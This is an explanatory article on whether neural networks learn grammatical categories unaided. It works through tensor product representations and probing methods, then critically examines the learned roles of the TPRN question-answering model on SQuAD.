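# Whether neural networks can learn interpretable compositional structure without being given a grammar

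## Roles, fillers and grammatical categories

Human languages have compositional structure: the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine. Linguists describe this structure with a grammar, which sorts words and phrases into categories such as noun, plural or subject and states rules for combining them. An artificial neural network starts with no such categories. It consists of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The network encodes each input, such as a word or sentence, as a vector, or list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Because such networks now handle language fluently, researchers have asked whether some of them learn grammatical categories on their own while learning a task such as answering questions, and whether a person can find those categories by examining the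 vectors.

A linguist draws *cats chase dogs* as a tree with a labelled place for each word. A neural network represents the same sentence as a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers that might begin 0.15, 0.30, −0.02. None of the numbers is marked "subject", so it is not obvious where to look for the sentence's structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) start from this mismatch in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The systems that now do best at language, logic and computer code use vectors, even though vectors seem poorly suited to representing them.

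Good performance alone does not show how a network works inside. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which yield a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining a name to a predicate. Another has memorised all hundred sentences separately, each with its meaning. Both say and understand the same things, but one could tell them apart by inspecting their internal states or by introducing a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker with the rule could then use the name with the other nine predicates. A network that answers questions well might resemble either speaker. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the design of neural networks guarantees that they will have such a rule, and the dispute over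 whether networks are in some sense symbolic has continued since.

### The categories

The sentence *The boy eats one apple* illustrates most of the elementary grammar needed here. It is an example from *Working Group on Core and Oblique Arguments and Adjuncts* by Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates the grammar of many languages in a common scheme. A part of speech is a class of words. In this sentence, *the* is a determiner, *boy* and *apple* are nouns, *eats* is a verb and *one* is a numeral. Number is the difference between singular and plural, as in *boy* and *boys*. An English verb has to match its subject in number, as in *the boy eats* and *the boys eat*.

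A predicate, such as *eats*, is an expression used to say something about the things a sentence mentions. In the semantic sense, predicates include adjectives as well as verbs. For example, *runs* in *the girl runs* and *tall* in *the tall girl* both describe the girl. Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) use the term in this sense in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*.

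Words also group into phrases of different types. *One apple* is a noun phrase whose main word is the noun *apple*. *How many teams* is a question phrase, which combines a question word with a property that the answer must have.

Subject and object are grammatical functions. Universal Dependencies' *Simple Verbal Clauses* uses these names for the core arguments of a predicate, which in English are noun phrases without a preposition. In *The boy eats one apple*, *the boy* is the subject and *one apple* is the object. English nouns look the same in both functions; only pronouns change form, as *he* and *him* do. The subject is not always the agent, the participant who acts. In *One apple was eaten by the boy*, the apple is the subject but the boy is the agent. In simple active sentences about eating or chasing, the subject is also the agent, so these sentences cannot show which of the two a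 network has learned.

A network needs more information to encode some of these categories than others. *Boy* is a noun wherever it appears, so a network can identify its category just by recognising the word. Whether *boy* is the subject depends on the rest of the sentence, so to encode that, a network has to represent the word together with its place.

### Binding words to places

The simplest way to represent several words in one vector is to add their vectors, but this loses the order of the words. If *cats* is (1, 0) and *dogs* is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) in either order. Adding the vector for *chase* doesn't change this, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* get the same representation. Researchers call such an encoding a bag of words, because it records which words are present but not how they are arranged. The same problem arises in arithmetic, where, as McCoy and colleagues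 point out, 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the general question of how a network can join a piece of information to the position it occupies.

A network could give every combination of word and role its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. Sums of these vectors would distinguish the two sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, find this implausible for natural language because there are far too many combinations. With 10,000 words and 20 roles, the network would need 200,000 vectors, compared with 10,020 if words and roles had separate vectors and a fixed operation combined them. The vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object also need not have anything in common, so such a network would be Evans's memoriser.

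Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplied such an operation. His scheme treats a structure as a set of fillers in roles. A filler is a content element, for example the word *cats*. A role is the position or function that a filler has in the structure, for example subject or third item. Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r. Binding combines them by the tensor product (for two vectors, the same as the outer product), written f ⊗ r. The result is a matrix that holds each number of f multiplied by each number of r. To represent the whole structure, one adds up these matrices:

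f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

This sum is a tensor product representation (TPR). With two numbers per vector, we can calculate it by hand. As before, *cats* = (1, 0) and *dogs* = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). We can leave the verb out of the sum because it is the same in both sentences.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| *cats* ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *dogs* ⊗ object | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
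| **Sum: *cats chase dogs*** | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| *dogs* ⊗ subject | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| *cats* ⊗ object | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Sum: *dogs chase cats*** | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different representations. Unbinding recovers a filler from a representation, given the filler's role. Each role has an unbinding vector, whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The unbinding vector for the subject is (1, −1), since its dot product with the subject vector (1, 0) is 1 and with the object vector (1, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0. The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1).

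Applying the subject's vector (1, −1) to each row of the matrix for *cats chase dogs* gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the top row and 1 − 1 = 0 for the bottom row, so the result is (1, 0), which is *cats*. The object's vector (0, 1) gives 0 for the top row and 1 for the bottom row, which is *dogs*. The same two vectors recover *dogs* as subject and *cats* as object from the other matrix.

Smolensky proved that exact recovery is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the object vector were (2, 0), twice the subject vector, any vector that gave 0 with the object would also give 0 with the subject, so no vector could unbind the subject alone. If all roles share one vector, the TPR becomes a bag of words. But role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a separate role for the verb would need a third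 number. In general, n independent roles need vectors of at least n numbers.

One can also try to unbind with the role vector itself, without computing anything else, but other fillers then mix into the result. In the example, unbinding with the subject's own vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), an equal mix of *cats* and *dogs*. For role vectors of equal length, the mixing increases as the angle between them shrinks, and there is none when they are at right angles. Some overlap between roles may be tolerable, since McCoy and colleagues say that unbinding can in practice remain highly accurate when the roles are not strictly independent.

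Real networks do not arrange their numbers in a tidy matrix, so McCoy and colleagues allow for a further step, W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Here W and b turn the matrix into one long vector and may also stretch, rotate and shift the vector space. After this step, a person can't interpret the individual numbers by looking at them, but the geometric relations between sentences can survive, and a network can easily undo the transformation.

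The algebra does not specify what the roles are. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues illustrate this in *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks* with the number 87, which is eight tens and seven ones in ordinary English but four twenties and seven ones in Lincoln's "four score and seven". A role scheme is a hypothesis about which roles the elements of an input have. For sentences, the scheme might use grammatical roles (subject, verb, object) or count words from the left. Both schemes fit *cats chase dogs* equally well, because the subject is also the first word, so more varied sentences are needed to distinguish them.

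Smolensky offered the TPR as a way to design networks. In 1990 he thought learning methods were not yet strong enough for a network to find representations of language unaided, and he added that if one ever did, someone would still have to explain how the representations worked. Since then, some researchers have built networks with empty role slots and let training determine what the slots are for, as Palangi and colleagues did for question answering. Others have taken ordinary networks and tested whether a TPR can reproduce their vectors.

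### What "without being given a grammar" means

A network learns "without being given a grammar" if nobody supplies it with parse trees (diagrams of how the words of a sentence group together), part-of-speech tags or other grammatical annotation, and its training does not reward it for getting the grammar right. For example, the question-answering network of Palangi and colleagues learned from passages of text, questions and answers.

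That network still had quite a lot built in. It started from GloVe vectors, which an earlier program had computed from which words occur together in large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors probably carried some information about parts of speech before training on the task began. The designers also fixed the number of role slots in advance and added a term to the training objective that favours a single slot for each word, which in effect built in the assumption that categories exist without specifying what they are.

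The training text also comes from people, who follow a grammar. McCoy and colleagues allow that symbolic structure may emerge in a network only if symbolic systems produced its training data. That possibility narrows the question without making it trivial. Experiments on such networks may show whether training on a task is enough to recover regularities that the writers put into the text, but not whether a network could develop a grammar from data that had none.

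A researcher can interpret a network using knowledge that the network was not given. To say that a slot stands for plurals, the researcher has to know what a plural is. Some methods also require the researcher to propose a role scheme before the analysis begins, but that scheme is not part of the network's input.

### Three claims about a category

The claim that a network "has" the category plural could mean that one can read the category from the network's vectors, that the vectors are partly built from it, or that the network uses it to produce its output. Later evidence supports these three readings to different degrees.

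Reading is the easiest to show. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from the vectors. If the vectors are TPRs, a probe for the subject works much as (1, −1) did above, as Zhang and McCoy show. But a probe for a grammatical category can succeed just by identifying the word, because many words belong almost exclusively to one category, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Decodability*. The network may encode *boys*, *apples* and *dogs* as three different words without encoding anything that plurals have in common.

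To test whether a category helps make up a network's vectors, one can reverse the probe and predict the vectors from known features. Shen and colleagues do this, then leave out one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction gets. For BERT, a text network, leaving out grammatical features made the prediction worse even when features of the individual words stayed in, so grammar contributed information beyond the word features. Leaving out the word features did more damage. In a speech network that the researchers had tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers' vectors. McCoy and colleagues distinguish finding structure *in* vectors, which probes do, from testing the structure *of* vectors, which requires rebuilding them.

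Neither result shows whether the network uses the category. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by editing a representation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The TPR shows what to edit. For example, the researcher can subtract *cats* ⊗ subject from the matrix for *cats chase dogs* and add *dogs* ⊗ subject. The new rows are (0, 0) and (2, 1), and unbinding gives *dogs* for both roles. If a network's output after this kind of edit matches what it would produce for *dogs chase dogs*, the network relies on the binding.

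Probes do not always show which information a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network ignores something.

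Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a change in output after an intervention shows that a component matters but not what it does, and that other parts of a network can partly compensate for damage. They ask researchers to state beforehand which quantities should change and which should stay the same. For example, a test of a grammatical role could predict that, after the edit above, the answer to "Who is chasing?" will change from cats to dogs and the answer to "Who is being chased?" will still be dogs.

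## A question-answering network built with empty role slots

A researcher looking for roles in an ordinary network first has to find where in the vectors they might be. Palangi and colleagues avoided that search by reserving places for roles in their Tensor Product Recurrent Network (TPRN). It has one set of slots for roles and another for fillers, which they call symbols. The slots start out empty, and after training a person can look up which ones the network used for each word.

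### The task

TPRN learned from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For a paragraph about rain and snow, one question is *What causes precipitation to fall?* and the answer is *gravity*. Because every answer is a stretch of the paragraph, a network only has to output the positions where the answer starts and ends.

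The crowdworkers were told to use their own words, and the web page stopped them from copying text out of the paragraph. Matching the question's words against the paragraph in order is therefore often not enough to find the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that 64.1% differed in syntax from the sentence containing the answer, even after they had rephrased the question as a statement. For example, the answer to *What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?* is in a sentence that begins *Current faculty include*, where *faculty* is the subject, as it is not in the question. A network could benefit from tracking such differences, although the data doesn't label them.

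### The layer that changed

TPRN is a modified version of BiDAF, a network that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, built for this kind of task. BiDAF has six layers:

1. A small network turns the letters of each word into a vector.
2. A table supplies the word's GloVe vector, which stays fixed during training.
3. Two LSTMs adjust the vector of each word to its context.
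4. An attention layer compares every word of the passage with every word of the question.
5. More LSTMs read through the passage again, now with information about the question attached to each word.
6. The output layer gives every position in the passage a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being its end.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a text one word at a time and carries a vector forward from each word to the next. Its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of each entry in the vector it keeps. In the third layer, one LSTM reads from left to right and the other from right to left.

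Palangi and colleagues replaced the LSTMs in BiDAF's third layer and changed nothing else in the design. The fifth layer still consists of ordinary LSTMs, so although the slots can show how TPRN encodes a word, the steps from that encoding to the answer are as hard to interpret as in BiDAF.

### From a word to a matrix

A word reaches the third layer as a vector w, made from 100 numbers of GloVe and 100 numbers computed from its letters. The layer also receives v′, its own encoding of the previous word. For the first word, v′ is all zeros. From these two it computes

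a_S = f(W_S w + U_S v′ + b_S)

a_R = f(W_R w + U_R v′ + b_R)

The network learns the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The function f is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector a_S has 100 entries, one for each symbol, and a_R has 20, one for each role. Each entry measures attention, or how much that symbol or role contributes to the word's encoding. The attention is "soft" because the network can spread it over several symbols or roles. The sigmoid acts on each entry separately, so the entries don't have to add up to 1.

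Each symbol and each role also has a learned vector of ten numbers. The symbol vectors are the columns of a matrix S (10 by 100), and the role vectors are the columns of a matrix R (10 by 20). Multiplying by the attention gives one blended symbol vector, s = S a_S, and one blended role vector, r = R a_R. The layer binds the two with the tensor product:

v = s ⊗ r = S B Rᵀ, where B = a_S ⊗ a_R

B is a 100-by-20 matrix with one entry for each pairing of a symbol with a role. Suppose there were only two symbols and two roles, and the attention was (0.9, 0.1) for the symbols and (0.8, 0.2) for the roles. The rows of B would then be (0.72, 0.18) and (0.08, 0.02), which is mostly the first symbol in the first role, with smaller weights on the other three pairings. If the attention were (1, 0) for both, B would contain a single 1, and v would be exactly the first symbol's vector bound to the first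 role's vector.

Only v goes on to the later layers. It is a 10-by-10 matrix, so it has 100 numbers, as many as each LSTM in BiDAF's third layer produces for a word. An LSTM can set its 100 numbers more or less freely, but in TPRN the ten numbers in s and the ten in r determine all 100, which severely restricts what the layer can record about a word.

In Smolensky's scheme, one matrix holds the sum of all the bindings in a sentence. TPRN instead makes a separate matrix for each word, with roughly one binding in it, and Palangi and colleagues say the model uses TPRs only to a modest degree. Separate matrices make interpretation easier. Twenty role vectors of ten numbers each cannot be linearly independent, so unbinding might not recover each filler exactly from a sum of many. Having one binding per word avoids this problem, and in any case a researcher can read the choice of role directly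 from the 20 numbers in a_R.

The left-to-right half of the layer has no access to later words. When it computes a role for *boy* in *The boy eats one apple*, it has processed *the* but not *eats*, so if any of its roles stands for subjects, the network must assign that role before reaching the verb. Palangi and colleagues interpret the roles using this half, applied to the questions in SQuAD.

### A penalty for spreading attention

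During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce a number called the loss. Most of the loss in TPRN comes from the task. This part is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct start of the answer, plus the same for the correct end. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, this part is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91.

Palangi and colleagues added a penalty, which they call quantization, for each of the two attention vectors:

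Q(a) = Σ aᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (Σ aᵢ² − 1)²

The first term is zero only when every entry is 0 or 1, which still allows a vector of all zeros or all ones. The second term excludes these because it is zero only when the squares of the entries add up to 1. Both terms are therefore zero only when one entry is 1 and all the others are 0, a pattern called one-hot.

| Attention | First term | Second term | Penalty |
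|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty has a weight of only 0.00001 in the loss, so an even split between two symbols adds less than 0.000004 for a word, which is negligible compared with a task loss of 0.91. But the penalty grows quickly when many slots are active. A word with attention of 0.5 to all 100 symbols has a penalty of about 582, which adds 0.006 to the loss. The term therefore probably does more to stop the network from using dozens of symbols at once than to make it choose between two. Palangi and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to the weight.

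After training, the network uses the attention values from the two equations above without forcing them to be one-hot. Palangi and colleagues did this deliberately, hoping that approximately discrete choices would bring the advantages of combining separate parts without the rigidity. Some of the choices are only loosely discrete. For the role that the researchers associate with plurals, the average attention from the word *they* was 0.4, where a one-hot choice would give 0 or 1. At that level, other roles account for 84% of the squared length of the attention vector.

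### The scores and the claim about performance

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines SQuAD's two standard scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a correct one, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit. It is twice the number of words shared by the network's answer and the correct one, divided by the total number of words in both. If the correct answer is *within a cloud* and a network outputs *cloud*, the exact match is 0. F1 is 2/3, because the answers share one word and have three in total without the article.

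Palangi and colleagues compared TPRN with BiDAF, which they retrained from its published code. The last row shows the scores Seo and colleagues reported for BiDAF.

| | Development EM | Development F1 | Test EM | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPRN | 63.8 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.3 |
| BiDAF, retrained | 62.8 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 76.8 |
| BiDAF, as first reported | 67.7 | 77.3 | 68.0 | 77.3 |

TPRN is about a point ahead on the development set and half a point behind on the test set. These differences are too small to rank the two networks.

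The retrained BiDAF scores almost five points lower in exact match than the original on the development set, but only one point lower on the test set. The scoring program may be one reason. In the notes to AllenAI's code, *Bi-directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, the developers describe their built-in scorer as "a bit harsher" than the official one. If Palangi and colleagues used the built-in scorer for both networks, their comparison is still fair, but TPRN's 63.8 is not comparable with the original BiDAF's 67.7.

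These scores are all out of date. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at an F1 of 86.8, well above either network. Two years later, *BERT* (2018) reported that a set of seven BERT networks scored 87.4 on exact match and 93.2 on F1 on the test set, compared with 82.3 and 91.2 for people. TPRN's scores still matter for judging whether the role slots made the network worse at its task.

Palangi and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "no performance penalty need be paid" for the gain in interpretability, but they interpreted the roles of a smaller TPRN than the one in the table. The TPRN in the table had 600 symbols and 100 roles instead of 100 and 20, and its symbol vectors had 15 numbers instead of 10. It also had an LSTM-like gate on its output. Such a gate scales each entry of a vector separately, so after gating, the matrix for a word need not be the product of one symbol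 vector and one role vector. Because the larger network had more capacity and a looser structure, its scores cannot show that the smaller one performs as well.

*Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports scores for the smaller network, which had 100 symbols and 20 roles and was the one the researchers went on to interpret. It reached an exact match of 65.34 and an F1 of 74.86, below the 68.0 and 77.3 that Seo and colleagues had reported for BiDAF. That version's abstract reports "only a few percentage-point reduction in accuracy", which is the better description of the interpreted network. The loss may be partly avoidable, because the researchers kept the training settings that Seo and colleagues had tuned for BiDAF and did not retune them for TPRN.

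### What the designers supplied and what training found

Besides the slots and the penalty, the designers supplied the tensor product that binds a symbol to a role, and they used one shared set of symbols and roles for all words in both passages and questions. The network learned the vectors for the symbols and roles, and the weights that determine which of them each word gets. Apart from the penalty, its only training signal was whether it had pointed to the right answer.

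TPRN has so few slots that some grouping of words was almost inevitable. If every choice were strictly one-hot, the layer could produce only 100 × 20 = 2,000 different encodings, and the rest of the network could not distinguish words that shared a symbol and a role. Soft attention relaxes this limit, but there is still pressure to reuse slots. Because TPRN could have grouped words by topic, by frequency or in some way that no linguist would recognise, the evidence about grammar has to come from which words it grouped together.

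The GloVe vectors may already contain information about parts of speech, which would complicate that evidence. When Seo and colleagues removed the GloVe vectors from BiDAF, its exact match on the development set fell from 67.7 to 55.5. Removing the vectors computed from letters lowered it only to 65.0. That experiment does not show how much of GloVe's contribution comes from information about grammar and how much from information about meaning. A more direct test would be to train TPRN with random word vectors and check whether similar roles appeared.

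GloVe does not explain why grammar should end up in the roles instead of the symbols. Before examining the network, Palangi and colleagues predicted that symbols would represent word meanings and roles would represent grammatical categories. But the two attention equations have the same form and inputs, and the tensor product treats symbols and roles alike. The only difference in the design is that there are 100 symbols and 20 roles. The smaller set may suit grammar, since there are fewer grammatical categories than word meanings, but any difference in what the two sets represent had to emerge in training.

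## What the learned roles meant and how closely they matched grammar

To interpret a role, Palangi and colleagues looked at which question words the network had assigned to it. They first divided each word's role attention vector by its length, so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. With only three roles, for example, an attention vector of (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) has length 0.7 and becomes about (0.86, 0.43, 0.29). They counted a word as assigned to a role if its scaled attention to that role was above a threshold set for the role. Finally, they looked for a grammatical category that most of the role's words shared.

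Selecting role 10 is a much weaker condition than selecting role 9 because its threshold is much lower. The threshold for role 9 is 0.65, so the role has to account for more than 42% of the vector's squared length. The threshold for role 10 is 0.25, or about 6% of the squared length, and a word could pass a threshold that low for 15 roles at once.

Precision and coverage describe how well a role matches a category. Precision is the share of the words the role selects that belong to the category, and coverage is the share of the category's words that the role selects. If a role selects ten words from a text with 90 nouns, and nine of the ten are nouns, its precision for nouns is 0.9 and its coverage is 0.1.

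### Determiners and predicates

Role 9 comes closest to a textbook category. Of the words assigned to it, 96% are determiners. It covers 76% of the occurrences of *the*, 52% of *an*, 46% of *a* and 36% of *its*, as well as 8% of *of* and 3% of *Century*. It covers 70% of *a*, *an* and *the* combined. Palangi and colleagues don't report its coverage of all determiners, which also include *this*, *every* and the *which* in *which logo*.

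A program could find these determiners with a list of three or four words, so a role that captures them need not reflect any analysis of the sentence. But a list can't explain why the layer does not select role 9 for 24% of the occurrences of *the*. The layer receives the same word vector for *the* every time, so the difference must come from the earlier words in the question. The researchers do not say in which contexts this happens, so we can't tell whether the variation follows any grammatical rule.

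Palangi and colleagues associate role 17 with predicates. Of the words the network assigns to it, 82% are verbs or adjectives. English usually puts these on opposite sides of the noun, so they interpret the role as semantic rather than syntactic. But the network assigns only 4% of verbs to role 17, so monitoring the role would be a poor way to tell whether the network had recognised a verb.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why high precision is not enough to justify a label. They imagine a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It responds to the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" then has a precision of 1, just like the correct label "pet", because everything the unit responds to is an animal. Only the coverage, which is 0.5 for "animal", reveals that the label is too broad. Coverage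 alone has the opposite weakness. The label "dog" has a coverage of 1, although the unit also responds to cats. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names the other way round, calling precision "recall" and coverage "precision".)

They also tested 18 measures on units from real image and language networks. When they doubled the number of inputs with the correct label by choosing extra ones at random, precision did not fall for any unit. When they removed half of the labels, coverage fell for fewer than half of the units. Five measures passed both tests, including F1, which here is twice the product of precision and coverage divided by their sum. F1 is about 0.81 for role 9 and about 0.08 for role 17. Both values are rough because Palangi and colleagues calculated coverage for a narrower group of words than precision. Even so, "determiner" is a fair description of role 9, whereas "predicate"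 is much too broad for role 17. Role 17 may stand for some narrower class of words that happen to be mostly verbs and adjectives.

Low coverage also occurs with newer methods. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained without labels to rewrite a network's vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, they collected texts that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts did not explain these results, since human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable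 from the originals, compared with 83% for further real examples.

So most of those features were reliable, and role 17 would be an extreme case among them, although Tian and colleagues measured coverage of similar texts rather than of a whole grammatical category. They also describe a known cause of low coverage, which is that a general feature (e.g. mathematics) can stay inactive when a more specific one (e.g. algebra) is active. If other TPRN roles captured particular kinds of verbs, that could explain the missing 96%, but Palangi and colleagues report no such roles.

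### Plurals and subjects

For the plural and for subjects, the researchers compared pairs of words instead of measuring precision and coverage. In their main example for the plural, every occurrence of *areas* has attention above 0.25 to role 10, and every occurrence of *area* has less. Pronouns follow the same pattern, with average attention of 0.1 for both *he* and *him*, 0.4 for *they* and 0.6 for *them*. *She* and *her* were too rare to include.

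The separation between *area* and *areas* is complete, but the two words are spelled differently, so they enter the layer with different vectors. Role 10 could therefore be responding to the word alone. The pronouns make it less likely that the role simply detects a final *s*, since *they* and *them* don't have one, but their vectors also differ from those of *he* and *him*. A stricter test would use a noun with the same form in the singular and plural, such as *sheep* in *How many sheep were there?* and *Which sheep was the first clone?* In the first question, *many* shows that *sheep* is plural before the network reaches the noun.

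Role 6 has higher attention from subjects than from objects. The researchers set a baseline of 0.52 for *he* and *him* and 0.18 for *they* and *them*, and counted the occurrences above it:

| Word | Above the baseline | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| *he* | 111 | 124 |
| *him* | 1 | 27 |
| *they* | 77 | 77 |
| *them* | 0 | 34 |

Of the 262 pronouns, 248 are on the expected side of the baseline for their pair. But the baselines differ, so an attention of 0.3 would count as high for *they* and low for *he*. Palangi and colleagues call the two baselines "appropriate for the different pairs", which suggests no single threshold would have worked well for both. Without a common threshold, it is unclear how to use role 6 to decide whether another word, such as *boy*, is a subject.

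Spelling is again an alternative explanation, and here it matches the intended classification better than the role does. Classifying *he* and *they* as subjects and *him* and *them* as objects, from the word form alone, would give the intended answer in all 262 cases. The researchers do not describe the 13 occurrences of *he* with low attention, which would be worth examining because the word form can't explain them. They also label the role "subject/agent" without trying to separate the two. A passive question such as *When was he elected?*, where *he* is a subject but not an agent, could show which label fits better.

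*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives an example of a noun that is spelled the same as subject and object. *Love* is the subject of *love is blind* and the direct object of *greed can blind love*. If role 6 had high attention from *love* in the first sentence and low attention in the second, the difference would have to come from context. The same difference across many nouns would be much stronger evidence for a subject role than the pronouns are.

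### A phrase type that suits the task

Role 1 contains sequences of words such as *how many teams*, *what kind of buildings* and *what honorary title*. Palangi and colleagues interpret these as approximate question phrases, which they call "wh-restrictor phrases". But the role also contains *which logo was* and *what was the American*, which no standard grammar would treat as phrases. They say the sequences run from the question word to roughly the first content word after it. They don't report the role's precision or coverage for question phrases.

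These sequences make more sense as a guide to the answer. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a shortcut for SQuAD, which is to identify the type of thing the question asks for and then find something of that type in the passage close to other words from the question. For *When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?*, one looks for a date near the church's name and finds 1688–1692. They take the type from either the question words, such as *when* or *how many*, or the first noun phrase after *what* or *which*, such as *year* in *what year did*.

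Role 1 picks out almost the same part of the question. Even *what was the American* fits, since it runs from *what* into the first noun phrase after it. The shortcut is often enough to answer questions in this dataset. FastQA, a fairly simple network that Weissenborn and colleagues designed with the shortcut in mind, reached an F1 of 77.1 on the test set, almost the same as BiDAF's 77.3. Among the FastQA answers they inspected, the shortcut accounted for about 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes.

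Marking these words would therefore help a network trained to answer SQuAD questions, whether or not it represents phrases in general. Role 1 looks more like a category of "words that indicate what kind of answer is needed" than like any category in a grammar book. This could be tested by training the same network on a task where the type of answer does not matter and seeing whether a similar role appears, or by changing the attention to role 1 in *how many teams* and seeing whether the network stops answering with a number.

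### The Doctor Who study

Many of the questions mention the television series *Doctor Who*, and these give better evidence that the roles depend on context. In *Doctor Who travels*, "Doctor Who" is a proper noun that names one character. In *does the first Doctor Who see*, it is a common noun, because there is more than one Doctor Who. The spelling is the same in both, so a network that distinguishes them has to use the rest of the question.

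Palangi and colleagues found that role 7 is active for the common noun and inactive for the name. They compared role 7 with the Stanford tagger, a standard program that labels parts of speech and, unlike TPRN, was trained on hand-labeled text. The last row of the table shows a rule that always answers "proper noun".

| | Errors on 167 proper nouns | Errors on 18 common nouns | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
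| Stanford tagger | 37 | 9 | 46 |
| TPRN, role 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Always "proper noun" | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Role 7 was right in 44 of the 46 cases that the tagger got wrong, but the tagger did so badly on these phrases that beating it means little. The textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (2021) advises always comparing a classifier with one that picks the most frequent class. Here that baseline makes only 18 errors, so role 7 should be compared with it rather than with the tagger. Role 7 still makes clearly fewer errors. However, the number of common nouns is small and not quite certain. In a closer look at phrases such as *the first Doctor Who*, the researchers count 19 common nouns and 11 tagger errors.

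The network reads from left to right, which limits what role 7 can represent. In *the first Doctor Who serial*, *first* describes the serial and *Doctor Who* is a name, but the network has not yet seen *serial* when it assigns the role. If two questions were identical through *Doctor Who* and only the next word showed whether the phrase was a name or a common noun, the network would have to assign the same role in both. Its success therefore depends on earlier clues, perhaps just an ordinal number before the phrase. Since the researchers discuss role 7 only for *Doctor Who*, there is no evidence that it marks common nouns in general.

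The word *Who* in the name *Doctor Who* provides a second test. The tagger labels it as a question word in all 167 cases, but TPRN keeps it out of role 1, the role for question phrases, in 81% of them. In the other cases, *Who* comes soon after a real question word, and the network includes it in the phrase that this word began. All 30 genuine uses of *who* as a question word in these sentences select role 1. In *Who is the producer of Doctor Who?*, the network correctly treats the two occurrences differently. Spelling can't explain the difference, because both begin with a capital letter, but the network only needs to detect that the previous word was *Doctor*.

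A third comparison provides almost no evidence in the network's favour. In five questions containing *to Doctor Who*, the tagger mislabels *Doctor* as a verb four times, while the network's attention to role 17 is near zero in all five. Palangi and colleagues count this as a success for the network. But role 17 misses 96% of verbs, so even if *Doctor* had been a verb in all five questions, there would be about an 82% chance that the network selected the role in none of them (0.96⁵, if the cases are independent).

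### What the symbols meant

The researchers predicted that symbols would represent word meanings. To check this, they took 120,950 words in context from the development set and assigned each to the symbol whose vector was most similar to the word's blended symbol vector. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Then they listed the closest words for each symbol and judged by inspection whether these shared a meaning.

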